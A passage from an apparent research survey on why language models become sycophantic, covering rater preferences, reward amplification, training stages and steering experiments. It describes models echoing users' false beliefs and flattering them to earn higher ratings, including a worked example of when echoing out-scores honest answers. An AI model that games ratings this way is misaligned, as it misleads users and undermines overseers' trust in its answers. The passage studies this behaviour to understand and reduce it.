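A second experiment tested whether the gap predicts behavior. The researchers sampled several responses from another model and kept the one the reward model scored highest, a procedure called *best-of-N*. Taking more samples increases the optimization pressure without further training. More samples increased agreement with the user's error on prompts with a positive gap and reduced it on prompts with a negative gap.

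The same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the responses, so a match between the two is not surprising. But the experiment does show that a gap measured on one model's instructed responses carries over to responses that another model gives without such instructions. The researchers also compared a model before and after reinforcement learning and found more sycophancy after it. This is weaker evidence for the theory, because it involves one pair of models and because the increase appeared over the full set of prompts, most of which had a negative gap under the reward models tested.

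The paper goes on to derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel the amplification.

### How accurate the inference has to be

Neither the theorem nor the experiments vary how well the policy can infer the rater's belief. The derivation lets the policy choose a separate distribution of responses for every prompt, which assumes it can tell any two prompts apart. In the experiments, the user's opinion or doubt was in the prompt. If parents ask only about cake, a real policy may be unable to tell which of them believe the sugar story, and then it cannot give each group the answer that group prefers.

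The following example uses invented numbers and again accounts for how accurately the policy infers the rater's belief. A question has two possible answers. The rating gives 0.6 weight to matching the rater's belief and 0.4 to matching the truth. The rater's belief is right 70% of the time. The policy knows the truth 90% of the time and infers the rater's belief correctly with probability *q*. All errors are independent.

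**Answering from knowledge.** The policy gives the true answer 90% of the time. It matches the rater when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. The expected rating is

0.6 × 0.66 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.756

**Echoing the inferred belief.** The policy matches the rater with probability *q*. It gives the true answer when it correctly reads a true belief or misreads a false one, with probability 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*. The expected rating is

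0.6*q* + 0.4(0.3 + 0.4*q*) = 0.76*q* + 0.12

Echoing the rater's belief gets a higher rating than answering from knowledge once *q*, the policy's accuracy at reading that belief, exceeds about 0.84, so echoing raises the rating at 95% accuracy but not at 70%. At the threshold, the two strategies get the same rating, but switching from knowledge to echoing cuts the share of true answers from 90% to about 63%.

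The rating scheme is the same for both policies. When the rater's belief is false, agreeing always earns 0.6 and correcting 0.4. A policy that infers the rater's belief better collects the extra 0.2 more reliably.

Knowing more about the subject works in the other direction, up to a point:

| How often the policy knows the truth | Expected rating for answering from knowledge | Accuracy of inference above which echoing earns more |
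|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.628 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.756 | 0.84 |
| 99% | 0.814 | 0.91 |
| 100% | 0.820 | 0.92 |

A new model that knows more and infers raters' beliefs better may therefore become more or less sycophantic. Raising knowledge from 90% to 99% prevents sycophancy if inference improves from 80% to 90%, but not if it improves to 95%. Even perfect knowledge doesn't prevent it if the policy infers raters' beliefs very well, because this rating scheme puts more than half its weight on belief.

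Changing the rating scheme is more effective. If the policy's own answers are right 90% of the time, echoing the rater's belief never scores higher than giving those answers when the weight on belief is below about 0.37, even if the policy infers that belief perfectly. With no weight on belief, echoing scores at most 0.7, the rate at which the rater is right, while the policy's own answers score 0.9. A better model of the rater then doesn't make echoing the higher-scoring strategy.

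When the prompt states a belief, *q* = 1 and echoing earns 0.88, so the threshold matters only for beliefs the policy has to infer.

Several of the assumptions favor echoing. Policies learn from text written by people, so they probably share raters' mistakes more often than they would if the two made mistakes independently. A policy that answered from its own knowledge would then match the rater more often, which would raise the threshold. The example also treats the rater's belief as fixed. A father who changes his mind after reading a good explanation would reward the correction, so a policy that can explain well has less to gain from echoing him.

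The example also has a sharp threshold because it compares two fixed strategies. With the exponential weights described above, a policy would shift gradually toward the strategy with the higher reward.

### Users who check what surprises them

The illustration and the reward gap both depend on agreement being rewarded directly. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) ask whether sycophancy could be advantageous without that reward. Their model is theoretical and concerns a company's reputation, and the paper has no experiments.

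A user asks an AI model about an unknown quantity and conveys her own estimate. The model combines this estimate with its own noisy signal of the true value, giving more weight to the signal the more precise it is. The company has advertised high precision, perhaps based on mathematics benchmarks. The user does not know whether the model is as precise on her topic, and it is in fact less precise.

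The company chooses in advance a rule for turning the model's estimate into an answer. It wants the user to become as confident as possible that the model is of the advertised quality. A model of that quality would always report its honest estimate. The user knows the rule and updates her opinion by Bayes' theorem. She may also check an answer, which shows her the true value. The company is not directly penalized when she checks or directly rewarded when the model agrees with her.

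Cheng and Reshidi prove that honest reporting is never the company's best choice, however the user checks. If she checks every answer with the same probability, the company's best rule is to exaggerate by moving answers away from what she believes. A precise model relies more on its evidence, so its answers tend to lie farther from her starting estimate. If a less precise model reported honestly, its answers would tend to stay closer to that estimate, which would reveal its lower precision.

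In one of the paper's numerical examples, the advertised model puts a weight of 0.97 on its evidence and the actual model puts 0.3. Suppose the user expects 100 and the actual model's honest estimate is 110. The best answer is about 118 if she never checks, about 112 if she checks a quarter of answers, and 110.6 if she checks all of them. Checking discourages exaggeration because a checked answer that strays from the honest estimate tends to land farther from the truth, but it never removes the exaggeration completely.

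The direction can change if the user mostly checks answers that surprise her. A check hurts the less precise model even when it reports honestly, because its errors tend to be larger than the advertised model's would be. She checks answers close to her belief less often, so the company gains by moving some answers toward that belief.

In the same example, suppose the probability of a check is zero for an answer that matches the user's expectation and rises toward 25% as answers become more surprising. The best rule is then sycophantic for about 85% of the model's estimates. It still exaggerates the most extreme estimates, because a bolder answer there hardly raises the probability of a check.

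More generally, there is an incentive to agree when checking rises steeply enough with surprise. For any fixed range of estimates over which checking rises, the best rule is sycophantic throughout the range if the advertised precision is high enough, because a company that makes stronger claims for its model has more to lose from each check.

Sycophancy fades when the model's actual precision is either very low or close to what is advertised. If the model is nearly as precise as advertised, checks reveal little. If it knows almost nothing about the topic, its honest estimates all lie close to the user's belief, and the company has to spread them out to make the model look informed. Sycophancy should therefore differ between topics in ways that do not follow from the size of the gap between advertised and actual precision.

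These results are for estimates on a continuous scale, and yes-or-no questions such as the one about sugar can work differently. Cheng and Reshidi point to an earlier economic model by Gentzkow and Shapiro with two possible answers, one of them more likely in advance. An honest but noisy source contradicts the likely answer more often than a perfect source would, so agreeing with expectations makes it look better. In that model, a source that cares about its reputation conforms even if nobody checks selectively.

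A rational user also may not check surprising answers more often. In the continuous model, a surprising answer is more likely to come from a precise source, so a user who only wants an accurate estimate has less reason to check it. Checking surprising answers more often makes sense if the consequences of an error grow quickly enough with how surprising the answer is. For example, an employee whose boss will blame her only for mistakes that depart from current practice has good reason to check answers that recommend a change.

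Developers would not eliminate this incentive by removing rewards for agreement from training. A rater who looks up only the claims they disagree with could create a similar incentive, because errors that match the rater's belief would go unpenalized. The incentive should be strongest where the policy is uncertain. If the policy is right about sugar, a father who looks up its claim is unlikely to lower its rating and may raise it.

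In Cheng and Reshidi's model, checking every answer equally would remove the advantage of agreement but cause some exaggeration. The company's rule uses the user's belief in both cases. It moves answers toward her belief when she checks surprising answers, and away from it when she checks all answers equally. Knowing her belief more accurately would help the company do either.

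## Whether raters reward agreement, and when models learn it

The argument's first premise is that raters reward agreement more than it deserves. A reward model only approximates the raters whose choices it learned from, so researchers have also studied those choices directly and looked for sycophancy in models not yet trained on any rater choices.

### What people choose in preference data

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from the Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers judged answers to their own messages. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the worker's choice:

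probability of choosing A over B = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if reply B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is a weight estimated from the workers' choices, and σ is the logistic function from the reward model's training rule. Estimating all the weights together shows how much one feature matters when the others are equal.

On new pairs, the formula predicted 71.3% of choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which reply was chosen. Truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen. No feature changed a reply's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so matching the user's beliefs would raise a 50% chance to about 56% at most.

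The weight on matching beliefs does not show how often workers rewarded agreement with false statements, because workers who wrote something true and rightly picked the reply that agreed can also raise it. The formula controls for truthfulness, but only as GPT-4 judged it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues dealt with this problem by grading the user's claim as well as the response. They applied their seven-step scale of agreement to three datasets and counted how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one:

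| Dataset | Who judged | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dataset | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site for comparing models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The two responses most often tied on agreeableness. When they differed, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

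These figures cover every kind of claim, and the margins were often largest where agreement was appropriate. On valid factual claims, they were 14.5 points in Anthropic's dataset, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. The premise is about claims that call for correction, and for those the results varied by dataset. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's dataset and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the less agreeable response. Higher stakes raised the overall margin from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but lowered it from 12.5 to 2.9 in Anthropic's dataset.

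The premise that raters reward agreement therefore seems to hold for some groups and not for others. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, which is where Itai Shapira and colleagues expected the strongest bias. Anthropic's crowdworkers also judged answers to their own questions, but their margin on invalid moral claims was small. Chatbot Arena's margins may also reflect other differences between the two answers, which usually come from different models. Community Alignment, the newest dataset, shows the weakest preference for agreement, but its age may not be the reason, because its annotators and format also differ.

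Even raters who reward agreement only when the user is right could produce a sycophantic policy. A reward model can detect agreement from the prompt and response alone, but it needs knowledge to tell whether the user's claim is true. If most claims in a dataset are true, a reward model that scores all agreement highly will predict most choices well, but it will also reward the policy for agreeing with false claims, such as the father's claim about sugar. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it by training a model on the datasets.

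### Raters who are persuaded

A rater can also choose a sycophantic response because it is convincing. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers messages in which somebody else stated one of the 266 misconceptions. Each message came with two replies, one that corrected and explained the mistake and one that agreed with it. The agreeing reply was the one that a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Five workers judged each pair, and they could not look anything up.

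The workers usually preferred the correction, but less often when Claude 2 was less sure that the misconception was false. They had not written the messages, so agreement did not flatter them. Those who preferred the response that agreed had either shared the misconception or believed a good argument for it. A policy earns approval from such raters by writing persuasively about things they can't check, and it needs to know little about what any particular rater believes.

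Sharma and colleagues gave the reward model used to train Claude 2 the same agreeing replies alongside corrections that said the user was wrong without explaining why. It scored the agreeing reply higher 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored the correction higher, though on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. The reward gap on a question like the one about sugar may therefore depend on how well the policy can explain the truth.

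### People judging advice about themselves

Few preference datasets show how people rate a chatbot that takes their side in a personal matter. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being someone whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that affirmed or disapproved of that person's actions. In the other, 800 people discussed a real past conflict of their own with an affirming or disapproving chatbot over eight turns.

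Participants rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the affirming source more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. In the live chats, they rated the affirming replies about 0.46 points higher in quality on a seven-point scale. A friendlier, more human-sounding style did not significantly raise the quality ratings, so the extra approval seems to have come from the endorsement rather than the tone.

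The affirming replies also made participants more certain that they had been right in their conflicts and less willing to make amends. When they wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received affirmation apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Many described the affirming models as "objective" or "honest", which suggests that people can reward sycophancy while believing they are rewarding good advice.

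These experiments are the evidence on premise 1 that comes closest to the case of the father, who judges an answer about his own belief. But they compare only endorsement with disapproval. The researchers left out a neutral condition because people often read neutral replies as affirming, so part of the difference may reflect a dislike of being criticized. Each participant also rated only one adviser, whereas most preference data come from comparing two responses, and the comparison might make flattery easier to notice.

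### What training on such judgments did

Sharma and colleagues measured three behaviors while optimizing against Claude 2's reward model, which was trained partly on the crowdworkers' choices. The behaviors were praising an argument more when the user liked it, changing an answer to fit the user's tentative suggestion, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Best-of-N sampling, with up to 32 responses from an earlier Claude model, reduced how often answers moved toward the user's suggestion and how often the mistake was repeated. But biased praise and repeated mistakes increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2.

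The same reward model thus made this behavior rarer under one procedure and more common under another. The procedures differed in starting model, prompts and optimization method, and the researchers did not establish which difference mattered. The result fits the theory of amplification, in which a reward's effect also depends on which responses the starting policy tends to give.

Best-of-N sampling consistently chose less sycophantic responses when the reward model's input began with an added exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. In a harder test, the researchers sampled 4,096 responses per misconception from a model instructed to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, a perfect judge would have found a truthful response about 75% of the time. Claude 2's reward model chose one about 25% of the time, so it failed to choose a truthful response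 in roughly two thirds of the cases where one was available.

#### The GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI soon withdrew, added ordinary users' judgments to the reward. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company's fuller account, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, still defended thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

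User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. In A/B tests, where different users get different versions, people responded well to the new one, which persuaded OpenAI to launch it. User approval could therefore have favored sycophancy both during training and in the choice of which model to release.

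This is strong evidence that a developer can make a widely used model more sycophantic by giving more weight to what users like. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs signal alone, because OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes acting together. It also does not show that the new model was better at inferring what users believed.

#### Judges told to reward support

A language model grader can reward agreement even when it has no belief of its own to protect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write instructions for judging responses by values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the instructions called for it. Those for social harmony favored responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

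For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a judge that emphasized the value and another with a judge that emphasized its opposite. The training method samples several responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases, compared with 36.93% for the opposite copies and 37.89% for a copy trained with a neutral judge. The gap between the value and opposite copies grew steadily from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 2.95 at step 1,000, as expected if optimization amplifies a bias in the reward.

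The effect had the same direction for all 20 values, but the researchers had chosen those values because judges applying them seemed likely to favor sycophancy. When they tried 20 random values, some increased agreement and others reduced it. So the experiment shows that kind-sounding instructions can reward sycophancy, but not how often they do. The policy also had little need to model its grader, because it could earn the extra reward by agreeing with whatever the user had said in the prompt.

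### Sycophancy before preference training

Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. *Don't Blame The Preferences* follows up on this in SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which are open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their developers released a copy of each model from every stage of training.

A *base model* has only learned to predict text, mostly from the internet. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains it to imitate example answers, the way GPT-3 was trained on the contractors' answers before it became InstructGPT. Preference training follows, using pairs of better and worse responses. The three models used direct preference optimization, or a variant of it, which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 then went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is normally used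 for tasks where software can check the answer.

The researchers tested each copy for three behaviors: giving up a correct answer after the objections from SycEval, matching the opinions in a user's biography, and the social sycophancy that ELEPHANT measures. Higher scores mean more sycophancy:

| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
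| Giving up correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Matching opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

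Every model's score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest late increase came in the final stage, after preference training, when OLMo 3's score on opinions rose from 81.8 to 93.5.

These results count against the view that preference training creates most sycophancy, but the percentages may understate its contribution. A model that agreed and disagreed equally often would score 50 on the opinion test. Measured from 50 instead of zero, OLMo 3's score after fine-tuning was 68% of its final level, not 85%. High scores also have little room to rise. Preference training raised Tülu 3's opinion score by only 7.2 points, from 84.8 to 92.0, but this roughly doubled the odds that the model agrees, from about 5.6:1 to 11.5:1.

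The social scores, by contrast, may exaggerate the effect of fine-tuning. Pulipaka and colleagues showed that ELEPHANT's validation measure responds to warmth as well as sycophancy. The scores also do not subtract a human baseline. Some of the jump from the base models to the fine-tuned ones probably comes from the fine-tuned models learning to write like a friendly assistant.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* also measures how strongly samples of training data activate a direction in each model's internal activity that separates agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing. Fine-tuning and preference data activated it to a similar degree on average, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. In every model, the four datasets that activated it most were fine-tuning datasets. Many of these contain named characters and cheerful words such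 as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly reflect persona and tone.

One result from the same analysis supports premise 1. In all three models' preference data, the chosen responses activated the direction more than the rejected ones did, so the data favored agreement at least slightly, even though training on them often didn't raise the scores.

#### Giving weight to a claim and backing down

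Between them, earlier studies traced the origin of sycophancy to nearly every stage of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that these studies often measured different behaviors. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from five families.

They measured, in log odds, how far a model's own answer led a suggested wrong answer, and how much a suggestion reduced that lead. If a suggestion reduces the lead by 2, a model with a lead of 1 will change its answer and a model with a lead of 3 will not, even though the suggestion had the same effect on both leads. Post-training multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20. A model can therefore change its answer less often after post-training, even if suggestions influence it just as much.

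Every base model already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and gave more to a professor's than to those of a stranger described as usually wrong. Yao and colleagues compared ten pairs of suggestions across the five model families and four sets of questions. The base model and its released version ranked the pair the same way in 196 of the 200 cases. But part of the effect involved no deference to anyone, since writing "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor saying that B was right.

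Backing down in conversation mostly appeared later in training. After a model answered correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that the researchers could measure mostly kept their answers, except for some that Qwen2.5 had given with low confidence. The released models generally gave up more than half of their least certain answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones. This behavior was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

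These findings may differ from the high scores that base models got for giving up correct answers in *Don't Blame The Preferences* because that test used stronger objections, with reasons and invented citations. Yao and colleagues also found that a stronger objection could change a base model's answer. Llama 3.1's base model usually kept its answer when the user only expressed doubt, but it switched about half the time when the user named another answer. Their method reads only the letter that a model would write next, so the results may differ for models that reason before answering.

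Both studies used small models, and neither tested reinforcement learning from a reward based on people's approval, the process that produced Claude 2 and the GPT-4o update. They show that a model can become sycophantic without that process, but not how much the process adds to sycophancy in larger commercial models.

### Agreement without a rater

Supervised fine-tuning involves no rater. It adjusts the model to make each word of an example answer more likely, given the words before it. If the assistants in the examples tend to agree with users, the model learns to agree too. A model can therefore be sycophantic without having learned to infer what its raters believe, or to use that inference to earn reward. Premises 2 and 3 need evidence beyond the fact that a model is sycophantic.

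Ratings may still have influenced the fine-tuning examples, because other language models wrote a sizable share of the data for SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and those models had already been through preference training. A new model could be copying a habit that raters rewarded in an older one. As a preliminary check, *Don't Blame The Preferences* scored a Stanford collection of human preference data, which activated the sycophancy direction less than either the fine-tuning or the preference data did. This result is consistent with an influence from the older models but does not establish it. Even if the influence is real, the new model needs no information about the raters to copy the habit.

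Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, deliberately produced a similar effect without using ratings or a reward. They took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, instructing it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten responses.

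The warm models gave wrong answers more often on all four tests of facts, medicine and resistance to falsehoods, by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The difference grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. About two thirds of that difference was present even when the user stated no belief, so warmth reduced accuracy in general as well as increasing sycophancy. The average difference also grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and shrank to 5.24 when they expressed admiration for the model.

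Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the damage. The warm models scored nearly as well as before on general knowledge and mathematics, except that the small Llama lost 8.6 points on knowledge. Training for warmth seems to have left the models' knowledge mostly intact but made them less likely to give correct answers when those were unwelcome.

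The researchers suggest two possible reasons. In human conversation, warmth often goes with avoiding contradiction, so a model that learns one may pick up the other. Alternatively, all five models were already working assistants before the experiment, so raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in their earlier training. Either way, sycophancy increased without training that gave the models new information about their raters.

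Inferring what someone believes can still matter to a model that only imitates. Suppose the father asks about cake and never mentions sugar. To predict how a friendly adviser would answer him, a model has to work out what he probably believes. A model that does this better will go along with more parents if the advisers in its examples usually do, and correct more parents if those advisers usually correct them, even though no reward is involved.

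## Whether the model's internal picture of the user drives agreement

A policy needs some picture of the father to predict what he believes about sugar. But it could form that picture without using it, or agree with him without having one. Behavior alone often can't distinguish these cases, because copying an opinion from the prompt and inferring what someone wants to hear can produce the same answer. Researchers have therefore looked inside open models, mainly with three methods.

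Researchers use *linear probes* to read one piece of information, such as the user's age, from a model's internal activity. With *steering*, they add a chosen direction to that activity while the model writes and check whether the response changes. With *causal mediation*, they run the model on two prompts, copy part of its activity from one run into the other, and measure how much the answer changes.

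A probe can detect information in a model even if the model doesn't use it. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on questions where the user doubted its first answer. Probes on the model's multilayer perceptrons, one type of component, detected with up to 97.3% accuracy whether it was dropping a correct answer. But steering those components slightly lowered the model's accuracy after the user's challenge, from 42.6% without steering to 39.6%. Steering a small set of *attention heads*, which move information between positions in the text, raised accuracy to 53.6%. Those heads drew heavily on the user's expressions of doubt.

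### Reading a user's attributes

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for an internal picture of the user in Llama 2 Chat 13B. They had language models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users of different ages, genders, education levels and social classes. Probes identified each attribute with 94–98% accuracy.

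Steering changed the model's replies to suit whichever group the researchers chose. When a user asked about transportation to Hawaii, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the model's picture of the user's social class to low, it said there were no direct flights. Steering had changed a factual claim, as well as the tone or the choice of advice.

The probes' accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers only on the words and letter sequences in the conversations. These classifiers scored 98% on age, 92% on gender, 97% on education and 96% on social class, almost the same as the probes. The probes may have picked up how the imaginary users talked, without the model having drawn any conclusion about them. A better test would use conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

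The steering results don't depend on the probes' accuracy, but they only show what happens when a researcher pushes the model's activations in some direction. The activations may not move that way on their own when the model talks to a poorer user. Age and class are also only indirect clues to what the user believes and wants to hear, which is the information a sycophantic model would need most.

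### What models assume a user wants

Cheng and colleagues propose that models are sycophantic because they misjudge what users want. To study those judgments directly, they ask a model to describe the user before it replies, a method they call Verbalized Assumptions. They use "assumptions" as shorthand and do not claim that models have beliefs.

In the open-ended version, the model lists its three most likely "mental models" of the user and gives each a probability. One prompt came from a Reddit user who parked in spaces reserved for pregnant women and others, and asked if that was so bad. GPT-4o gave a 50% probability that the user was annoyed by the reserved spaces, 30% that they were looking for justification, and 20% that they resented social norms.

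The researchers collected such descriptions for 500 prompts from each of six datasets. In the three datasets about personal advice and conflict, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase, appearing in 12–16% of responses on average. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro used it in more than a quarter of their responses to the Reddit posts. In a sample of ordinary chatbot conversations, the most common phrases were mostly about creative writing.

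The structured version asks for a score from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions. The researchers predicted how each would affect sycophancy:

| Assumption about the user | Predicted effect on sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Wants emotional support | Increase |
| Wants company | Increase |
| Wants to belong to a group | Increase |
| Wants validation | Increase |
| Is right | Increase |
| Knows more about the situation than the model | Increase |
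| Wants information and guidance | Decrease |
| Wants practical help | Decrease |
| Wants an objective view | Decrease |

The scores agreed moderately with human judgment. Three people rated 90 of the prompts on the same dimensions. In pairs of one prompt they had rated high and one they had rated low, the largest models' scores were higher for the first about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

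The scores also correlated with behavior. Models that rated a user as wanting emotional support tended to give more validation (0.62), and models that rated the user as right tended to accept the user's framing (0.47). Asking for the scores could itself make the next reply more sycophantic. The main argument would predict this if stating a picture of the user makes a model rely on it more. But the request mentions support and validation several times, and that wording alone may have led to more of both in the reply.

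### Steering the assumptions

To test whether the assumptions affect behavior, Cheng and colleagues trained 63 probes on the internal activity of the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Each probe predicted a score on one of the nine dimensions from the model's activity while it read the prompt. On new prompts, the probes for the larger model ranked high-scoring prompts above low-scoring ones 81–85% of the time.

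These probes appear to respond to more than wording. In one test, the researchers added a sentence such as "Assume the user is seeking emotional support" to some prompts and the same sentence with "not" to others. All but two of the probes scored the first version significantly higher, even though the two versions share almost all their words.

However, many of the scores came from GPT-4o, not Llama. A probe that predicts GPT-4o's description of a user from Llama's activity shows that this activity contains related information, but Llama might have described the user differently.

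For steering, the researchers changed the model's activity **h** as it wrote:

**h**_steered = **h** + α**v**

Here **v** is the direction the probe found, and α sets the strength, from −4 to 4. A positive α strengthens the assumption and a negative one weakens it. A judge model then scored the replies from 1 to 5 on the three behaviors from ELEPHANT: validation, indirectness and accepting the user's framing.

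Strengthening the six assumptions at the top of the table increased validation and indirectness. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help reduced validation and slightly reduced acceptance of the user's framing. Contrary to the prediction, strengthening the assumption that the user wanted an objective view made replies more indirect. This may be because a model steered away from objectivity gives its opinion more bluntly.

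Steering the assumptions also did little damage to the replies, lowering their score from a public reward model by about 10% at most. Steering along directions trained to detect sycophancy itself produced similar reductions in sycophancy but lowered the score more, in some cases by half or more. The researchers take this as a sign that assumptions about the user come earlier in the process that produces sycophancy.

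They also warn that the directions may not represent the assumptions themselves. Some other internal state could cause both the stated assumption and the sycophancy, or the probes could have found features of language that tend to accompany the assumption. For example, a direction that predicts "this person wants emotional support" may also encode emotional language. Adding it would then make any reply warmer, regardless of what the model had inferred about the user.

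The results are consistent with that possibility. Steering clearly affected validation but had only a small effect on framing, which is closer to accepting a false belief. ELEPHANT's original validation scorer often scored warmth as sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues checked their graded version against expert ratings, but some of the improvement could still be a change of tone.

On factual questions, steering had weak and inconsistent effects. Strengthening the assumption that the user knew more than the model made the larger Llama less accurate on trivia. On questions from cancer patients that contained a medical myth, steering had a significant effect for only two of the nine assumptions, and both effects were small. The researchers suggest that steering can't supply knowledge a model lacks, and that their automatic grading of the trivia answers may have added errors. If the same pattern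 held for the father's question, a model steered away from assuming he wants comfort would be less soothing about the party but might still tell him sugar was the problem.

### When a better picture would mean less agreement

Cheng and colleagues' results also challenge the main argument, because they suggest that the models' picture of the user is wrong in a way that encourages sycophancy. The researchers asked one group of crowdworkers to imagine asking an AI system a question and to choose whether they would mainly expect information, reassurance or empathy. Another group read the same questions as messages between people and chose what the asker mainly wanted.

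On questions written to seek validation indirectly, 94% of answers in the human condition were reassurance or empathy, compared with 58% in the AI condition. On 50 Reddit posts, the figures were 68% and 54%. The models' assumptions resembled those for human conversation, with average validation-seeking scores above 0.72. If the crowdworkers' answers describe what users want, a model with a more accurate picture of its users would offer less reassurance and more information.

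It would still reassure people, though, because even in the AI condition more than half of the answers on both sets were reassurance or empathy. The two groups also answered different questions, one about what they would expect and the other about what someone else was seeking. A person may expect facts from a chatbot, because software usually provides them, but still hope for comfort. A further test partly addresses this objection. Annotators judged what the writer of a message wanted, and they chose information and practical help more often when told the message was for an AI.

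A more serious reply is that people may not reward what they say they expect. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that reported expectations may differ from preferences, and Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that people can rate flattering advice highly while believing it is objective. Training a policy to raise ratings would still reward it for flattering such people after it learned what they expected.

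The two findings come from different people answering different questions. To compare them properly, researchers would need to ask the same users what they want from a reply and have them rate replies that do and don't provide it. The source of the models' assumptions is also uncertain. Cheng and colleagues attribute them to training on conversations between people, but training on ratings from people who liked being reassured could have produced the same assumptions. The study does not compare models before and after training on ratings.

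### How a stated opinion reaches the answer

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a simpler mechanism for agreement on factual questions that doesn't seem to need a picture of what the user wants. They studied three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user wrote, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)".

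The researchers copied activity from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time, and calculated how much of the original answer came back:

recovery = (*D*_patched − *D*_opinion) / (*D*_plain − *D*_opinion)

*D* is the correct answer's lead over the user's answer, in log odds. Suppose the correct answer leads by 4 without the opinion and trails by 2 with it. If copying one layer's activity gives the correct answer a lead of 1, the recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or one half.

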